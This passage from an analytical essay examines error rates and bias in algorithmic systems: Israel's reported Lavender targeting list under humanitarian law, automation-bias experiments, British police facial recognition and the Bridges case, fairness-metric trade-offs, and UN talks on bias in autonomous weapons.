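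The 10 percent figure is still uncertain. If the sample contained 300 people, the true error rate could easily have been from 7 to 14 percent, or about 2,600 to 5,200 people on a list of 37,000. A larger problem is that it is unclear what the staff counted as correct. +972 says in one passage that they checked for "affiliation with Hamas" and in another that the 10 percent were not members of Hamas's military wing. Hamas also ran Gaza's police and civil defence, whose workers are generally civilians. If the staff counted a police clerk as a correct flag, more than 10 percent of the people on the list were not lawful targets. An officer who worked with the team that trained Lavender said that the training data had included civil defence workers and employees of the Internal Security Ministry.

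The error rate also changes with the threshold. B. said that on days when the army ran short of targets, "we attacked at a lower threshold". The people whom a lower threshold adds have lower ratings than those already on the list, so more of them will usually be mistakes. With invented numbers, the effect might look like this:

| | People | Militants | Not militants | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
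| Listed at the first threshold | 20,000 | 18,000 | 2,000 | 10% |
| Added by lowering it | 17,000 | 10,200 | 6,800 | 40% |
| Whole list | 37,000 | 28,200 | 8,800 | 24% |

The report doesn't say which threshold the sample came from, or whether anyone repeated the check. The army could therefore quote an accurate 10 percent error rate from a sample drawn at the first threshold while it was bombing people in the second row. B. said that when the army defined a Hamas operative more broadly, the system began to include police officers and civil defence staff.

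A correct rating also doesn't guarantee that the right person dies. B. said the most common mistakes happened when a man had passed his phone to a son, a brother or a stranger. If the rating is right 90 percent of the time, the right man has the phone 90 percent of the time, and the two kinds of error are independent, only 81 percent of strikes will be aimed at a militant.

### Can a statistical list satisfy the duty to verify?

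Article 57 requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify a target, but it does not require certainty. Schmitt and Schauss (2019), in *Uncertainty in the Law of Targeting*, reject a single threshold of certainty, as do Schmitt and Merriam, so a 10 percent error rate is not automatically unlawful. Analysts working by hand also make mistakes, perhaps more of them. B. said he trusted a statistical system more than "a soldier who lost a friend two days ago".

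But the duty applies to each attack, so an error rate for the whole list can't show whether an officer met it. If ten minutes with the file would have shown that a man drove an ambulance, an officer who skipped that check did not do everything feasible, however many of the other names were fighters. According to its own statement, the IDF requires an independent examination of every target. If the six officers are right about what happened, the practice also broke the army's directives, so on this point the two sides disagree more about the facts than about the law.

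An army could reply that longer checks weren't feasible. At 20 seconds each, 37,000 checks take about 206 hours. At half an hour each, they take 18,500 hours, which 50 analysts working ten hours a day would need 37 days to finish. One officer said that nobody wanted to spend that much time on a junior militant. Human Rights Watch answers that an army that chooses a faster method of attack cannot then use the lack of time as an excuse. This argument is convincing for a planned strike on a man asleep at home, but weaker for a strike on a rocket crew about to fire, because the enemy then determines how much time the army has.

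Most legal writing has concentrated on the officer who approves the strike. Wolf (2025), in *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems*, starts earlier. An army first decides which groups are lawful targets, then chooses a method for sorting people and the features to sort them by. It then classifies each person and finally locates them. Wolf argues that the duty to verify applies at every stage and that some precautions do not involve the human operator. On that reasoning, taking civil defence workers out of the training data could be a legal obligation as well as good engineering. Wolf uses the +972 report only as an illustration because its factual basis is disputed.

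Other lawyers hold that armies can use such systems lawfully. Mimran, in *Artificial Intelligence in the Israel-Hamas War*, writes that an authorised intelligence officer must approve any target an analyst identifies, and that any AI tool must fit this procedure and humanitarian law. Articles of War's *AI-Based Targeting in Gaza* (2024) quotes Israeli experts who place Lavender at the "very preliminary stages" of creating and authorising a target. Margulies (2025), in *Benchmarks for Reducing Civilian Harm in Armed Conflict*, goes further, citing an argument that the duty of constant care for civilians includes trying to give attack planners more information through new technology such as AI. As with SKYNET, these arguments support investigating a man with a high rating, but they do not support bombing him because of that rating and a male voice.

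### Fifteen civilians for one junior militant

Proportionality also requires a judgement about each attack, as the IDF says. The officers described a fixed number of civilian deaths allowed for every junior militant, with nobody weighing the individual case.

A fixed number can legitimately be used to determine who must approve a strike. General Peter Gersten, a deputy commander in the US-led campaign against Islamic State, said that a strike expected to kill 15 civilians had required special permission from the head of US Central Command. The usual limit for low-level commanders was zero. In the practice the officers described, the number replaced the judgement itself.

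The choice of bombs makes the allowance harder to defend. According to the officers, the army considered junior militants too unimportant for guided bombs. An attacker who takes that view will have trouble arguing that killing one of them was worth 15 civilian lives. Article 57 separately requires attackers to choose weapons that minimise civilian harm.

The harm from a small error rate adds up across many strikes but is not visible in any single decision. A commander who is 90 percent sure of a target might discount the expected military advantage by a tenth, which will rarely change the decision on one strike. In 100 such strikes, about ten hit the wrong man. If each strike killed the full 15 civilians allowed, those ten would kill 150 bystanders and the ten misidentified men for no military advantage. The other 90 would kill 1,350 bystanders, so the allowance affects bystander deaths far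 more than the error rate does. The treaty compares the harm and advantage expected from each attack and does not add them up across a campaign. A lawyer could still use the pattern as evidence that commanders weren't properly weighing individual strikes.

Article 57 applies to "those who plan or decide upon an attack", which can include the commander who approved the list and whoever set the threshold. One officer said he had added about 1,200 people to the tracking system on his own initiative because the number of attacks had fallen. Israel, as a state, is responsible for its army's conduct, whichever officer made the mistake. Criminal guilt is harder to establish. In *Gaza* (2024), a news release on Israel's digital tools, Human Rights Watch says that acting on a tool's output without enough scrutiny violates the laws of war if civilians come to harm, but that only serious violations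 with criminal intent are "war crimes". A commander who knows that one name in ten is wrong, but not which one, may be reckless, and lawyers disagree about whether recklessness is enough for criminal guilt.

### The officer as a stamp of approval

B. said that he had "zero added value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval". Critical scholars see giving that approval as the officer's purpose. In *Death by Data*, Fitzgerald (2025) argues that promises of human oversight are largely an illusion when software works faster than people can follow, and that these promises make the killing look accountable. Fitzgerald adds that armies accept the system's failures in advance, so a wrongful death is no longer a reason to stop. One of the officers similarly said that "mistakes were treated statistically".

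John Emery, in *Probabilities towards death*, made a related argument before the Gaza war about "bugsplat", American software that estimates how many civilians a strike will kill. In Emery's view, the US military had moved from practical judgement to a "computational techno-ethics", which turns the moral dilemmas of killing into calculations. The argument fits Gaza's casualty estimates better than it fits Lavender's ratings. An officer whom Fitzgerald quotes from the +972 report said that the model for counting the people in a house "was not connected to reality", because it used lists of who had lived there before the war. The army bombed one house without knowing that several families were hiding in it. A commander who compares an outdated estimate with a fixed allowance has little left to judge. Better data would have corrected the estimate, but someone would still have had to decide how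 many deaths were acceptable.

Part of Fitzgerald's claim can be tested, since a reviewer who never rejects a wrong target is not a check. By B.'s account, his review could catch only mistakes about women, so it could not protect a civilian man whom Lavender had marked. Fitzgerald then extends responsibility to ordinary users of commercial software, including people whose video games may supply training data. That is too broad to help much in deciding who should answer for a particular strike.

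Campaigners against autonomous weapons have long demanded "meaningful human control", and Human Rights Watch now applies the phrase to software that only recommends targets. It wants decisions to be deliberate and informed, and made at a speed and scale within users' cognitive capacities. It calls for a moratorium on basing targeting decisions on AI until states meet these and other conditions. The disagreement is about whether such control is achievable. Fitzgerald's argument implies that a longer review could make the same practice look more respectable. Wolf considers human oversight essential but insufficient, because an officer reviewing the output cannot fix a bad definition or a bad training set. The experiments on automation bias test only how well people catch a machine's mistakes when they have the means to.

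### Experiments on bad advice

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports the largest of these experiments in a military setting, a survey of 9,000 adults in nine countries. Each respondent saw ten pictures of aircraft and had 7 or 10 seconds per picture to decide whether the plane was friendly or hostile. In most rounds, an AI system or a human analyst then offered advice, which was right or wrong at random, and the respondent could change their answer.

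Respondents changed 23 percent of their answers after advice. With AI advice, the predicted rate was 20 percent for people with the least background in AI, 25 percent for those with a moderate amount and 16 percent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in the technology. But the differences are modest, and changing an answer isn't necessarily a mistake. The advice was often right, and the average respondent had got only 2.65 of five practice pictures right, barely better than chance, so taking advice was sensible.

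Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 members of the original sample who were of similar age and had attended university. They looked only at the easier rounds, in which a careful respondent could check the AI's advice against the picture. Cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9 percent of trials, including those in which the advice was right, and the comparison group did so in 9.0 percent. When the advice was wrong, the predicted rates were 8 and 18 percent after adjustment for factors such as practice scores and background in AI. Cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often for an adviser with extensive testing as for one still in training, while the comparison group made almost no distinction.

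The study also reports that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 percent of trials, a sign of algorithm aversion, or undue distrust of machines. This figure is probably inflated, because the study defines following the advice as switching to it. Cadets who were right from the start, and whom the AI then agreed with, therefore seem to count as having rejected its advice. The cadets' 516 trials are about as many as all their easier rounds with AI advice, which suggests that the study didn't exclude these cases. Aversion can still be deadly. Kahn and colleagues cite the USS Vincennes, whose crew rejected its systems' correct identification of an Iranian airliner as civilian and shot it down in 1988.

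The results are encouraging about training, but they don't transfer easily to a targeting room. The cadets were students earning a little course credit, and they took a survey of about 12 minutes rather than reviewing dozens of targets over a shift. They committed to an answer before seeing the advice, whereas Lavender's users started with a name the machine had already marked. The advice in the experiment was also wrong about half the time. Kahn and colleagues cite a review that found people make more automation-bias errors when a system is consistently accurate. A system that is right nine times in ten may therefore get less scrutiny than a less accurate one.

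Human Rights Watch presents Lavender as a case of automation bias, which is only partly convincing. B. said officers came to rely on the system because it was usually right, which is how automation bias develops. But the officers also knew about the 10 percent error rate, and they said the army had asked them to treat the system's output essentially as an order. According to Kahn and colleagues, if procedures tell soldiers to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, the cause lies with the senior officers who wrote the procedures. Training B. to be more sceptical would have changed little while his instructions required only that the target be male.

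A better review would give the officer evidence that Lavender hadn't used and the authority to reject a target. Kahn and colleagues report that the most effective designs make users verify the output independently. The voice check could have done more if officers had compared the voice with a recording of the suspect, which might have revealed that his brother was using the phone. An army could test its review by planting the files of known civilians in the queue. If officers rejected eight in ten civilians and no militants, the review would reduce the share of wrong names on a list from one in ten to about one in 46.

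## Police facial recognition and unequal error rates

Nobody outside the Israeli army can check Lavender's error rate. Far more is public about the errors of British police facial recognition, partly because a man who had walked past the cameras in Cardiff challenged their use in court. Humanitarian law doesn't apply to peacetime policing, so the rules come from human-rights law, which protects private life, and equality law, which requires public bodies to consider whether their policies discriminate.

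South Wales Police used live facial recognition about 50 times between May 2017 and April 2019, at public events and in shopping streets. According to the Court of Appeal's *R (Bridges) v Chief Constable of South Wales Police* (2020), cameras on vans and poles filmed everyone who came within range. Software from the Japanese company NEC turned each face into a set of measurements and compared them with a watchlist of 400 to 800 people. The watchlists contained wanted people and suspects, but also missing people and some of possible interest for intelligence. If the similarity score for a comparison passed the threshold, an officer looked at the two pictures and decided whether colleagues nearby should stop the person. The system immediately deleted any face that matched nobody.

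### Counting the same errors twice

In 2018 the campaign group Big Brother Watch reported that police facial recognition was wrong nine times in ten, a figure that Aradau and Blanke repeat in *Algorithmic Surveillance and the Political Life of Error*. Most of the errors came from the Champions League football final in Cardiff in June 2017, where the system raised 2,470 alerts and the police classed 2,297 as false. The police blamed poor-quality watchlist photographs. For deployments from then until June 2018, the Court of Appeal gives 290 alerts, of which 208 were false. In total, 2,505 of the 2,760 alerts were false, or 91 percent.

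The cameras may have scanned about 500,000 faces in 2017 and 2018, in which case roughly 0.5 percent of faces set off a false alert. The true rate was probably a little higher, because the count of alerts stops in June 2018. This rate is useful to a shopper who wonders about being stopped, but an officer who hears an alert needs to know what share of alerts are false. As with SKYNET, the two rates are so far apart because the people sought are so rare. Neither rate measures how many wanted people walked past unnoticed, which nobody recorded.

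### The Bridges case

Edward Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner, said the cameras had scanned him in a Cardiff shopping street on 21 December 2017 and again at a defence exhibition in March 2018. He was not on a watchlist, and the system did not mistake him for anyone who was. With support from the rights group Liberty, he argued that the police should not have scanned him at all. The High Court rejected his claim in 2019, but the Court of Appeal upheld three of his five grounds of appeal in August 2020.

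Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights allows the state to interfere with private life only in accordance with the law. The Court of Appeal found that the rules left too much to individual officers, because they didn't clearly specify where officers could use the system or whom they could put on a watchlist. But the court held that the scanning was proportionate. In its press summary, it explained that the benefits were potentially great and the effect on Bridges was minor. This test, like the proportionality rule in war, applies to one case at a time, so it doesn't count the combined effect of small intrusions on half a million people.

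The equality ruling had more influence on engineers. Section 149 of the Equality Act 2010 requires public authorities to consider how a policy might affect different groups. An earlier version of this duty followed the inquiry into the murder of Stephen Lawrence, a Black teenager, which found institutional racism in the police. Because the duty concerns process, the judges didn't have to decide whether the software was biased. They noted that there was no clear evidence of bias, but ruled against the police because they had never tried to find out.

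A police constable had reviewed the 290 alerts and seen no bias, because white north Europeans accounted for 98 percent of the correct alerts and 98.5 percent of the false ones. The judges pointed out that the constable didn't know who had walked past without setting off an alert. If 1 percent of the crowd was not white, those people were about one and a half times as likely as white people to set off a false alert. If the share was 10 percent, they were only about a seventh as likely. The police couldn't find out the actual share because the system had deleted the faces to protect privacy.

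NEC's representative testified that its training data included a wide range of ethnicities, but said the data's exact makeup was commercially sensitive. Anil Jain, a computer scientist who gave evidence for Bridges, therefore couldn't say whether the product was biased. The judges accepted that a company might want this secrecy, but held that the police could not meet their own duty by trusting the vendor. Having an officer check every alert was not enough either, because people also make mistakes when they identify strangers. The court declared the use of the system unlawful but did not ban the technology.

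### From Gender Shades to police tests

By then researchers had shown how to measure bias without the vendor's help. For *Gender Shades* (2018), Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru collected photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries and labelled them by sex and skin type. They then tested products from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ that guessed whether a face was male or female. The overall error rates, between 6 and 12 percent, hid the difference between groups. The products were wrong about lighter-skinned men at most 0.8 percent of the time, but the error rates for darker-skinned women were 20.8 percent for Microsoft, 34.5 percent for Face++ and 34.7 percent for IBM.

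Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test for *Actionable Auditing* (2019). All three companies had released new versions, and their error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen to 1.5 percent at Microsoft, 4.1 percent at Face++ and 17 percent at IBM. Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not covered, had error rates of 31 and 22.5 percent for the same group. The comparison suggests that publicity led the three companies to reduce their error rates, although five companies are too few to prove it.

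Both audits are now old, and they tested how well software guesses a person's sex, whereas police use it to find one face among thousands. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tested that second task in 2019 with 189 algorithms from 99 vendors. African American women were more likely than other groups to receive a false match, ID Tech Wire reported, though NIST could not detect this difference in some of the most accurate algorithms. NIST still tests the products that companies submit, and they still vary widely, so one vendor's results are a poor guide to another's.

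British police asked the National Physical Laboratory, the national measurement institute, to test their facial recognition software. In 2022, London's Metropolitan Police recruited 401 volunteers, mostly through agencies for actors and extras, photographed them and had them walk repeatedly past cameras during real deployments. Because the testers knew who every volunteer was, they could count those who set off no alert, which the constable in South Wales could not do. Mansfield (2023), in *Facial Recognition Technology in Law Enforcement Equitability Study*, reported the results for NEC's software. The police summary, *Operational testing of facial recognition technology*, says that at some settings the results did not differ significantly between demographic groups. At lower thresholds, Black volunteers had more false matches, according to Biometric Update's *UK MPs examine Met Police use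 of facial recognition*. The Metropolitan Police said that the laboratory's first results gave it the confidence to resume a paused programme.

The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026) tested a newer live system on the same volunteers. At a threshold that some forces have used, the system recognised 89 percent of people on the watchlist. With 18,000 faces on the list, about one passer-by in 5,700 would set off a false alert, and with 1,800 faces, about one in 57,000. The false alert rate therefore depends as much on the length of the watchlist, which the police choose, as on the software.

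The laboratory called the system equitable at this threshold because the differences between groups were not statistically significant. But only three volunteers set off a false alert, even with a list of 180,000 faces. Two were Black and one was Asian, but three cases are too few to distinguish bias from chance. At a slightly lower threshold, the differences became significant, and the worst-affected group had a false-alert rate above 1 in 1,000, the limit that police guidance suggests for most deployments.

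### A threshold that cost too many leads

Police also search for suspects after a crime by comparing an image, such as a still from a security camera, with about 19 million custody photographs in the Police National Database. Forces run around 25,000 such searches a month. The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) covers the software police use for these searches, from the German company Cognitec. The testers searched about 180,000 photographs, first for volunteers whose picture was among them and then for volunteers whose picture was not. In the second set of searches, any match above the threshold was false.

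| Threshold | Right person found | False matches, all volunteers | White | Asian | Black |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.6% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 0.04% | 4.0% | 5.5% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 2.4% | 18.6% | 23.7% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 11.6% | 43.7% | 51.0% |

At a threshold of 0.80, searches for Black women produced a false match 9.9 percent of the time, compared with 0.1 percent for white women. At 0.90 there were no false matches, but the software missed some groups more often than others. It found 98 percent of the Asian volunteers who were in the database, 91 percent of the white volunteers and 87 percent of the Black volunteers.

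The person harmed by a false match is the one in the custody photograph, who may become a suspect. That person usually belongs to the same demographic group as the person the police are looking for, so the laboratory also estimated who would be falsely matched if searches had the same demographic mix as arrests. Based on its arrest figures, Black women would account for 1 percent of searches but 9 percent of the top false matches at a threshold of 0.70. White men would account for 69 percent of searches and 29 percent of those false matches. The laboratory adds that the choice of whom to search for can affect the outcome more than the algorithm's bias does. A critical security scholar would say much the same and then ask how the police make that choice.

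Jones (2026), in *Police*, a minister's written answer to Parliament, dates the first draft findings of bias to March 2024. According to Wilding and Boffey, in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, police chiefs learned of the bias that September and ordered a higher threshold, which greatly reduced the bias. The change also cut the share of searches that returned a possible match from 56 to 14 percent. Forces complained that they were losing leads, and the chiefs reversed the decision a month later.

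It is hard to tell how many of those leads were correct. In the laboratory, raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.90 removed only 7 percent of the correct matches, which suggests that many of the discarded leads were false. But the test photographs were sharp and mostly well posed. Blurred images from a street camera produce lower scores even for the right person, so a high threshold may have discarded many correct leads too. The police could have settled this by following up a sample of the discarded matches.

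The current setting is secret, but the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of the test puts the share of correct matches at the operational setting at over 99 percent, which corresponds to a threshold of about 0.80 or lower in the table. If 10,000 of the 25,000 monthly searches are for people who are not in the database, raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.85 would prevent about 250 false matches a month and lose about 240 correct ones. Anyone who thinks a false lead is as bad as a lost one would support that change, but a detective who expects to discard false leads easily would not.

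The Home Office relies on the detective's argument, since trained staff must review every match and look for other evidence before they act. Police inspectors found that this doesn't always happen. Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), which relays a Guardian report, quotes their finding that some investigators did not know a match was intelligence, not evidence. In a small number of cases, officers relied too heavily on matches. Forces had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches by November 2025, according to Wilding and Boffey, but nobody knows how many people they had questioned by mistake.

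A replacement from the French company Idemia did far better. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025) reports a range of thresholds at which the algorithm found every volunteer and made no false matches, so error rates did not differ between groups. Differences reappeared outside that range, and the test again used good photographs. Even zero errors in roughly 3,900 searches, the number of the second kind in the Cognitec test, would be compatible with a true false-match rate of almost 0.08 percent, or up to 19 false matches a month if forces kept searching at the present rate.

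### Fairness measures that conflict

An imperfect system can't perform equally for all groups on every measure. This became well known through a dispute over COMPAS, software that American courts use to predict whether defendants will reoffend. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that COMPAS had wrongly rated 45 percent of Black defendants who did not reoffend as higher risk, against 23 percent of white ones. The vendor replied that a given score meant about the same chance of reoffending in both groups, and both claims were largely right.

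Suppose a system flags people in two groups of 1,000. In each group, it catches 80 percent of the true cases and 80 percent of its flags are correct, so a flag is equally strong evidence in either group.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| True cases | 200 | 40 |
| True cases flagged | 160 | 32 |
| Harmless people flagged | 40 of 800 (5%) | 8 of 960 (0.8%) |

A harmless person in group A is six times as likely to receive a flag. The system could flag 5 percent of harmless people in group B as well, but that would mean 48 false flags beside the 32 correct ones, and only 40 percent of group B's flags would be right. In the notation used earlier, with *v* for the share of flags that are correct,

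*f* = *s* × *b*/(1 − *b*) × (1 − *v*)/*v*.

If two groups have the same sensitivity *s* and positive predictive value *v* but different base rates *b*, their false-positive rates *f* must differ unless *v* is 100 percent. Alexandra Chouldechova published this result in 2017. In 2016, Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan had proved a related result for calibrated scores, which has the same two exceptions of equal base rates and perfect prediction.

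The South Wales figures may be an example. Of the alerts about women, 82 percent were false, against 66 percent for men. If fewer women were on the watchlists, that could happen even if harmless women and men were equally likely to set off an alert. (Two women whose faces the software matched unusually often also accounted for many of the errors.)

The theorem is no excuse for the Cognitec results, though. The laboratory counted false matches only in searches for people who were not in the database, so base rates had nothing to do with the gap between Black and white volunteers. Idemia's algorithm had no such gap on the same photographs.

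The theorem's only political implication is that an official who promises equal treatment must specify which measure will be equal. Someone who will never commit a crime has reason to care most about *f*, while an officer deciding whether to act on a flag needs *v*. The theorem doesn't establish which matters more, or whether anyone should scan the crowd at all. It also takes the base rates as given, although the share of a group that appears on a watchlist partly reflects whom the police have stopped and arrested before.

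### Does criticism of errors help surveillance spread?

Aradau and Blanke argued in 2021 that campaigners who attack facial recognition for its errors may end up improving it. They compare the technology with nineteenth-century police methods. Alphonse Bertillon, who identified suspects in Paris by measuring their bodies, treated error as something careful work could keep within limits, and told his staff how far two measurements of one man could differ before they should doubt the match. In Aradau and Blanke's account, machine learning uses error as its raw material. Training adjusts the model to reduce the difference between its output and the data, so each remaining error is a reason to collect more data. After critics showed that systems failed on darker-skinned faces, developers gathered large numbers of photographs in Africa and Asia. Aradau and Blanke warn that pointing out errors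 could become "a continually receding intervention", and want critics also to ask who decides how much error is acceptable.

Aradau and Blanke's description of surveillance as permanent experimentation that feeds errors back into new models is technically imprecise. NEC's representative told the court that its software did not learn at all while customers were using it. NEC trained new versions in its laboratories about once a year, so improvement depends on a vendor deciding to retrain and a police force deciding to upgrade.

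Much of what happened later still fits the thesis. Vendors fixed their products within about a year of *Gender Shades*. The Bridges judgment required police to investigate bias, and the Metropolitan Police cited the kind of test that resulted as a reason to resume scanning. In November 2026 the British government announced a law requiring independent tests for bias, soon after paying to triple the number of facial recognition vans. In *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026), the Home Office also promises police forces a new search algorithm "without bias" from 2027.

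Other events fit less well. Aradau and Blanke themselves record that in 2020, after the Black Lives Matter protests, IBM stopped developing facial recognition, Microsoft promised not to sell it to police and Amazon suspended police use for a year. San Francisco and Oakland had banned it outright. Arguments about error were prominent in these decisions, so they can sometimes stop a technology, at least for a while.

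The police database is a harder case for the thesis, because criticism did not lead to prompt improvement. Cognitec told Biometric Update, for *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*, that later versions had much less bias, but the police were still running an old one. They also had a setting that reduced the bias, but gave it up to avoid losing leads. This is a very good example of "optimising" error if that means choosing the amount that suits the user, but a counterexample if it means steadily reducing errors. Outside critics also had little chance to press for a fix. In its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), the ICO, Britain's data protection regulator, complained that nobody had told it about the bias until the week before.

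Criticism on grounds other than error has not stopped the scanning either. Bridges won his privacy argument without showing that the system had misidentified anyone, and his case also eventually led to regulation. The expansion might have happened even without critics, since ministers justify it by pointing to arrests. The Home Office credits fixed cameras in Croydon, in south London, with 173 arrests in six months.

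The best reply to Aradau and Blanke is that fewer errors would mean fewer people harmed. In January 2020 Detroit police arrested Robert Williams, a Black man, in front of his family and held him for about 30 hours because software had wrongly matched his photograph to a shoplifter's. In London, officers detained Shaun Thompson, an anti-knife-crime activist, for 30 minutes after live facial recognition wrongly matched him. Critics who decline to demand better software, for fear of making it respectable, would leave people like Williams and Thompson to suffer from its errors.

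Wider use could cancel the benefit, since the number of false alerts is the error rate multiplied by the number of faces, but so far it doesn't seem to have done so. According to a news report in the AI Incident Database, the Metropolitan Police's system raised 10 false alerts in a year in which it scanned 3.1 million images, and officers dismissed four of them before approaching anyone. South Wales had about 2,500 false alerts from half a million faces. The forces, systems and thresholds differ, but the fall is far too large for those differences to matter much.

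Eight of the ten people were Black or from other ethnic minorities. As with the constable's figures, what this means depends on the ethnic makeup of the crowd that walked past. If 40 percent of the crowd belonged to minorities, chance alone would produce a result this lopsided in about one year in 80, compared with about one year in six if 60 percent did. The police also influence that percentage, because they choose where to park the vans.

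None of this would have satisfied Bridges, whom the system never misidentified. Big Brother Watch has said that even accurate live facial recognition gives the state too much power over its citizens. In August 2026, it and seven other groups asked Nottinghamshire Police to halt a planned roll-out (Collings, 2026, *EFF and Civil Society Groups Call on Nottinghamshire Police*). The government's proposed law would allow police to use the technology only where they believe wanted people could be present. That would narrow the discretion that the Court of Appeal objected to, but police could easily meet the condition in a large city centre on a Saturday.

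## The United Nations debate on bias in military AI

Equality law required British police to look for bias in their software, but no treaty on the conduct of war mentions bias. Since 2014, governments have met in Geneva to discuss rules for autonomous weapons, and some have tried to make those rules address bias. The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts arms such as incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. The convention's Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (GGE on LAWS) took over the talks in 2017. It works by consensus, so a single government can block proposed wording.

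### How bias entered the talks

In 2018 the Red Cross told the group in passing that built-in algorithmic bias could make a weapon unpredictable. A draft of the group's 2019 report went further and warned that such weapons could worsen racial and gender discrimination. According to the legal scholar Thompson Chengeta, no delegate contested the paragraph, but it was missing from the next version that evening. South Africa and Canada asked why, but the paragraph was not restored.

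Ten delegations, most of them Latin American, argued in 2021 that data sets can perpetuate gender and racial bias and so affect compliance with humanitarian law. The Global Observatory's *AI is Often Biased* (2021) describes the dispute over whether a draft framework should mention such biases. Opponents wanted more research into whether AI systems were biased, although *Gender Shades* had documented bias three years earlier. Their argument was stronger for weapons. UNIDIR (2024), the UN's disarmament research institute, acknowledged in a factsheet that evidence of bias was easy to find in civilian AI but that there was less research on military uses. UNIDIR had published one of the first studies of bias in military AI, Katherine Chandler's *Does Military AI Have Gender?*, in 2021.

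In May 2023 the Philippines asked the group to spell out the risks of racial and gender bias, Canada wanted to add age and disability, and Mexico wanted states to prevent bias rather than mitigate it. The final report adopted none of these suggestions and encouraged measures to "reduce unintended bias". The following March, several states submitted a working paper devoted entirely to bias. Cho (2024), in *What Works to Tackle Biases in Artificial Intelligence?*, counts ten sponsors, including Germany, Canada and Mexico. The group then held its fullest debate on bias up to that point, but Bode (2024), in *Falling under the radar*, warned that bias is as much a social problem as a technical one and that technical solutions would not be enough.

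The debate did not produce strong language. Under the December draft of the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), states "should" take measures to prevent and mitigate unintended bias "as much as possible", including bias in data sets. The clause contains the verb Mexico wanted but names no group of people. A separate clause covers automation bias in the same terms. The draft applies only to weapons that identify, select and engage a target without human intervention. It would therefore not cover Lavender, whose targets an officer approved, however biased its ratings were.

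The clauses still had support in the last week of talks. Human Rights Watch's statement of 1 September, *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026), urged states to keep them. Two days later, Armenia welcomed the revised draft's safeguards on bias, according to a transcript in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). The group adopted its report on 4 September. In a transcript from the following week, the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, Austria complained that a few delegations had forced fundamental changes at the last minute. Russia welcomed the report but saw no convincing argument for new restrictions.

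In November 2026 the treaty's members agreed to develop rules within two years. About 100 countries had wanted binding rules soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed this, according to The News International's *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026). The agreement leaves open whether the rules will be binding, so a clause on bias could become law, become advice or be left out.

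### What SIPRI counts as bias

Delegates also disagreed about what "bias" meant, including whether it could ever be desirable. Blanchard and Bruun (2024) distinguished two senses of the word in *Bias in Military Artificial Intelligence*, a paper from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), an independent institute that studies arms and conflict. In the neutral sense, a system leans towards some feature of its surroundings, as when a self-driving car trained in London works best there. The other sense implies unfairness. Governments that raised the subject were worried about unfairness, so Blanchard and Bruun suggested defining bias as skewed performance that leads a system to treat people differently, without justification, by race, gender, class or similar characteristics.

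SIPRI's *Bias in Military Artificial Intelligence and Compliance with International Humanitarian Law* (2025) added "unintentionally" to the definition of bias, so that a military system is biased if it is unintentionally inclined towards or against certain people in a way that is systemic and unfair. This excludes cases where an army deliberately programs a weapon to target an ethnic group.

SIPRI based the report on existing literature, five interviews and a workshop with 15 experts, who discussed hypothetical weapons. It therefore contains a careful account of how bias could cause harm but no measured error rates from any military system. It places the sources of bias at three stages:

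- **Society.** Existing inequalities shape the data. If news photographs of terrorists mostly show dark-skinned men, a system trained on them may associate dark skin with threat.
- **Development.** Engineers choose labels, objectives and proxies, which are measurable stand-ins for something they cannot measure directly. Raised arms might be the proxy for surrender.
- **Use.** The war changes while the training data do not. SIPRI cites evidence that the share of people with disabilities can rise from about 16 percent in peacetime to as much as 30 percent during a conflict. A system can also adapt to the prejudices of the officers who give it feedback.

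Bias from any of these stages can cause harm in two ways. The system may mistake a civilian for a target or fail to detect civilians who are present. SIPRI leaves out a third error, missing a real fighter, because it sees no humanitarian risk in it. That reasoning seems incomplete, because if a system misses women who fight and an army compensates by lowering the system's threshold for identifying fighters, the additional false positives will be men.

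### From a label to an unlawful strike

Armies assumed that men of a certain age in a certain place were fighters long before they had machine learning, and Blanchard and Bruun cite research on the practice. Suppose an army trains a classifier on old surveillance video in which analysts labelled any armed man of military age as a fighter, then uses it in two districts.

| | District A | District B |
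|---|---|---|
| Men of military age | 250 | 250 |
| Fighters among them | 25 | 25 |
| Fighters who carry a rifle | 20 | 20 |
| Civilian men who carry a rifle | 5 | 100 |
| Share of flagged men who are fighters | 80% | 17% |

In district B, where men hunt and fire rifles at weddings, the classifier flags 120 men, 20 of whom are fighters. The other 100 are civilians of military age, and they make up 44 percent of all such men in the district. No women, children or old men are wrongly flagged, so a false-positive rate averaged over the whole population would understate the danger to these men, as it could with SKYNET.

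The army's test may not reveal the problem. If analysts label the test videos by the same rule as the training videos, every flagged man counts as a correct result, and the classifier scores 100 percent in both districts. Collecting more video from district B would not help unless somebody found out who the men were and changed the labels.

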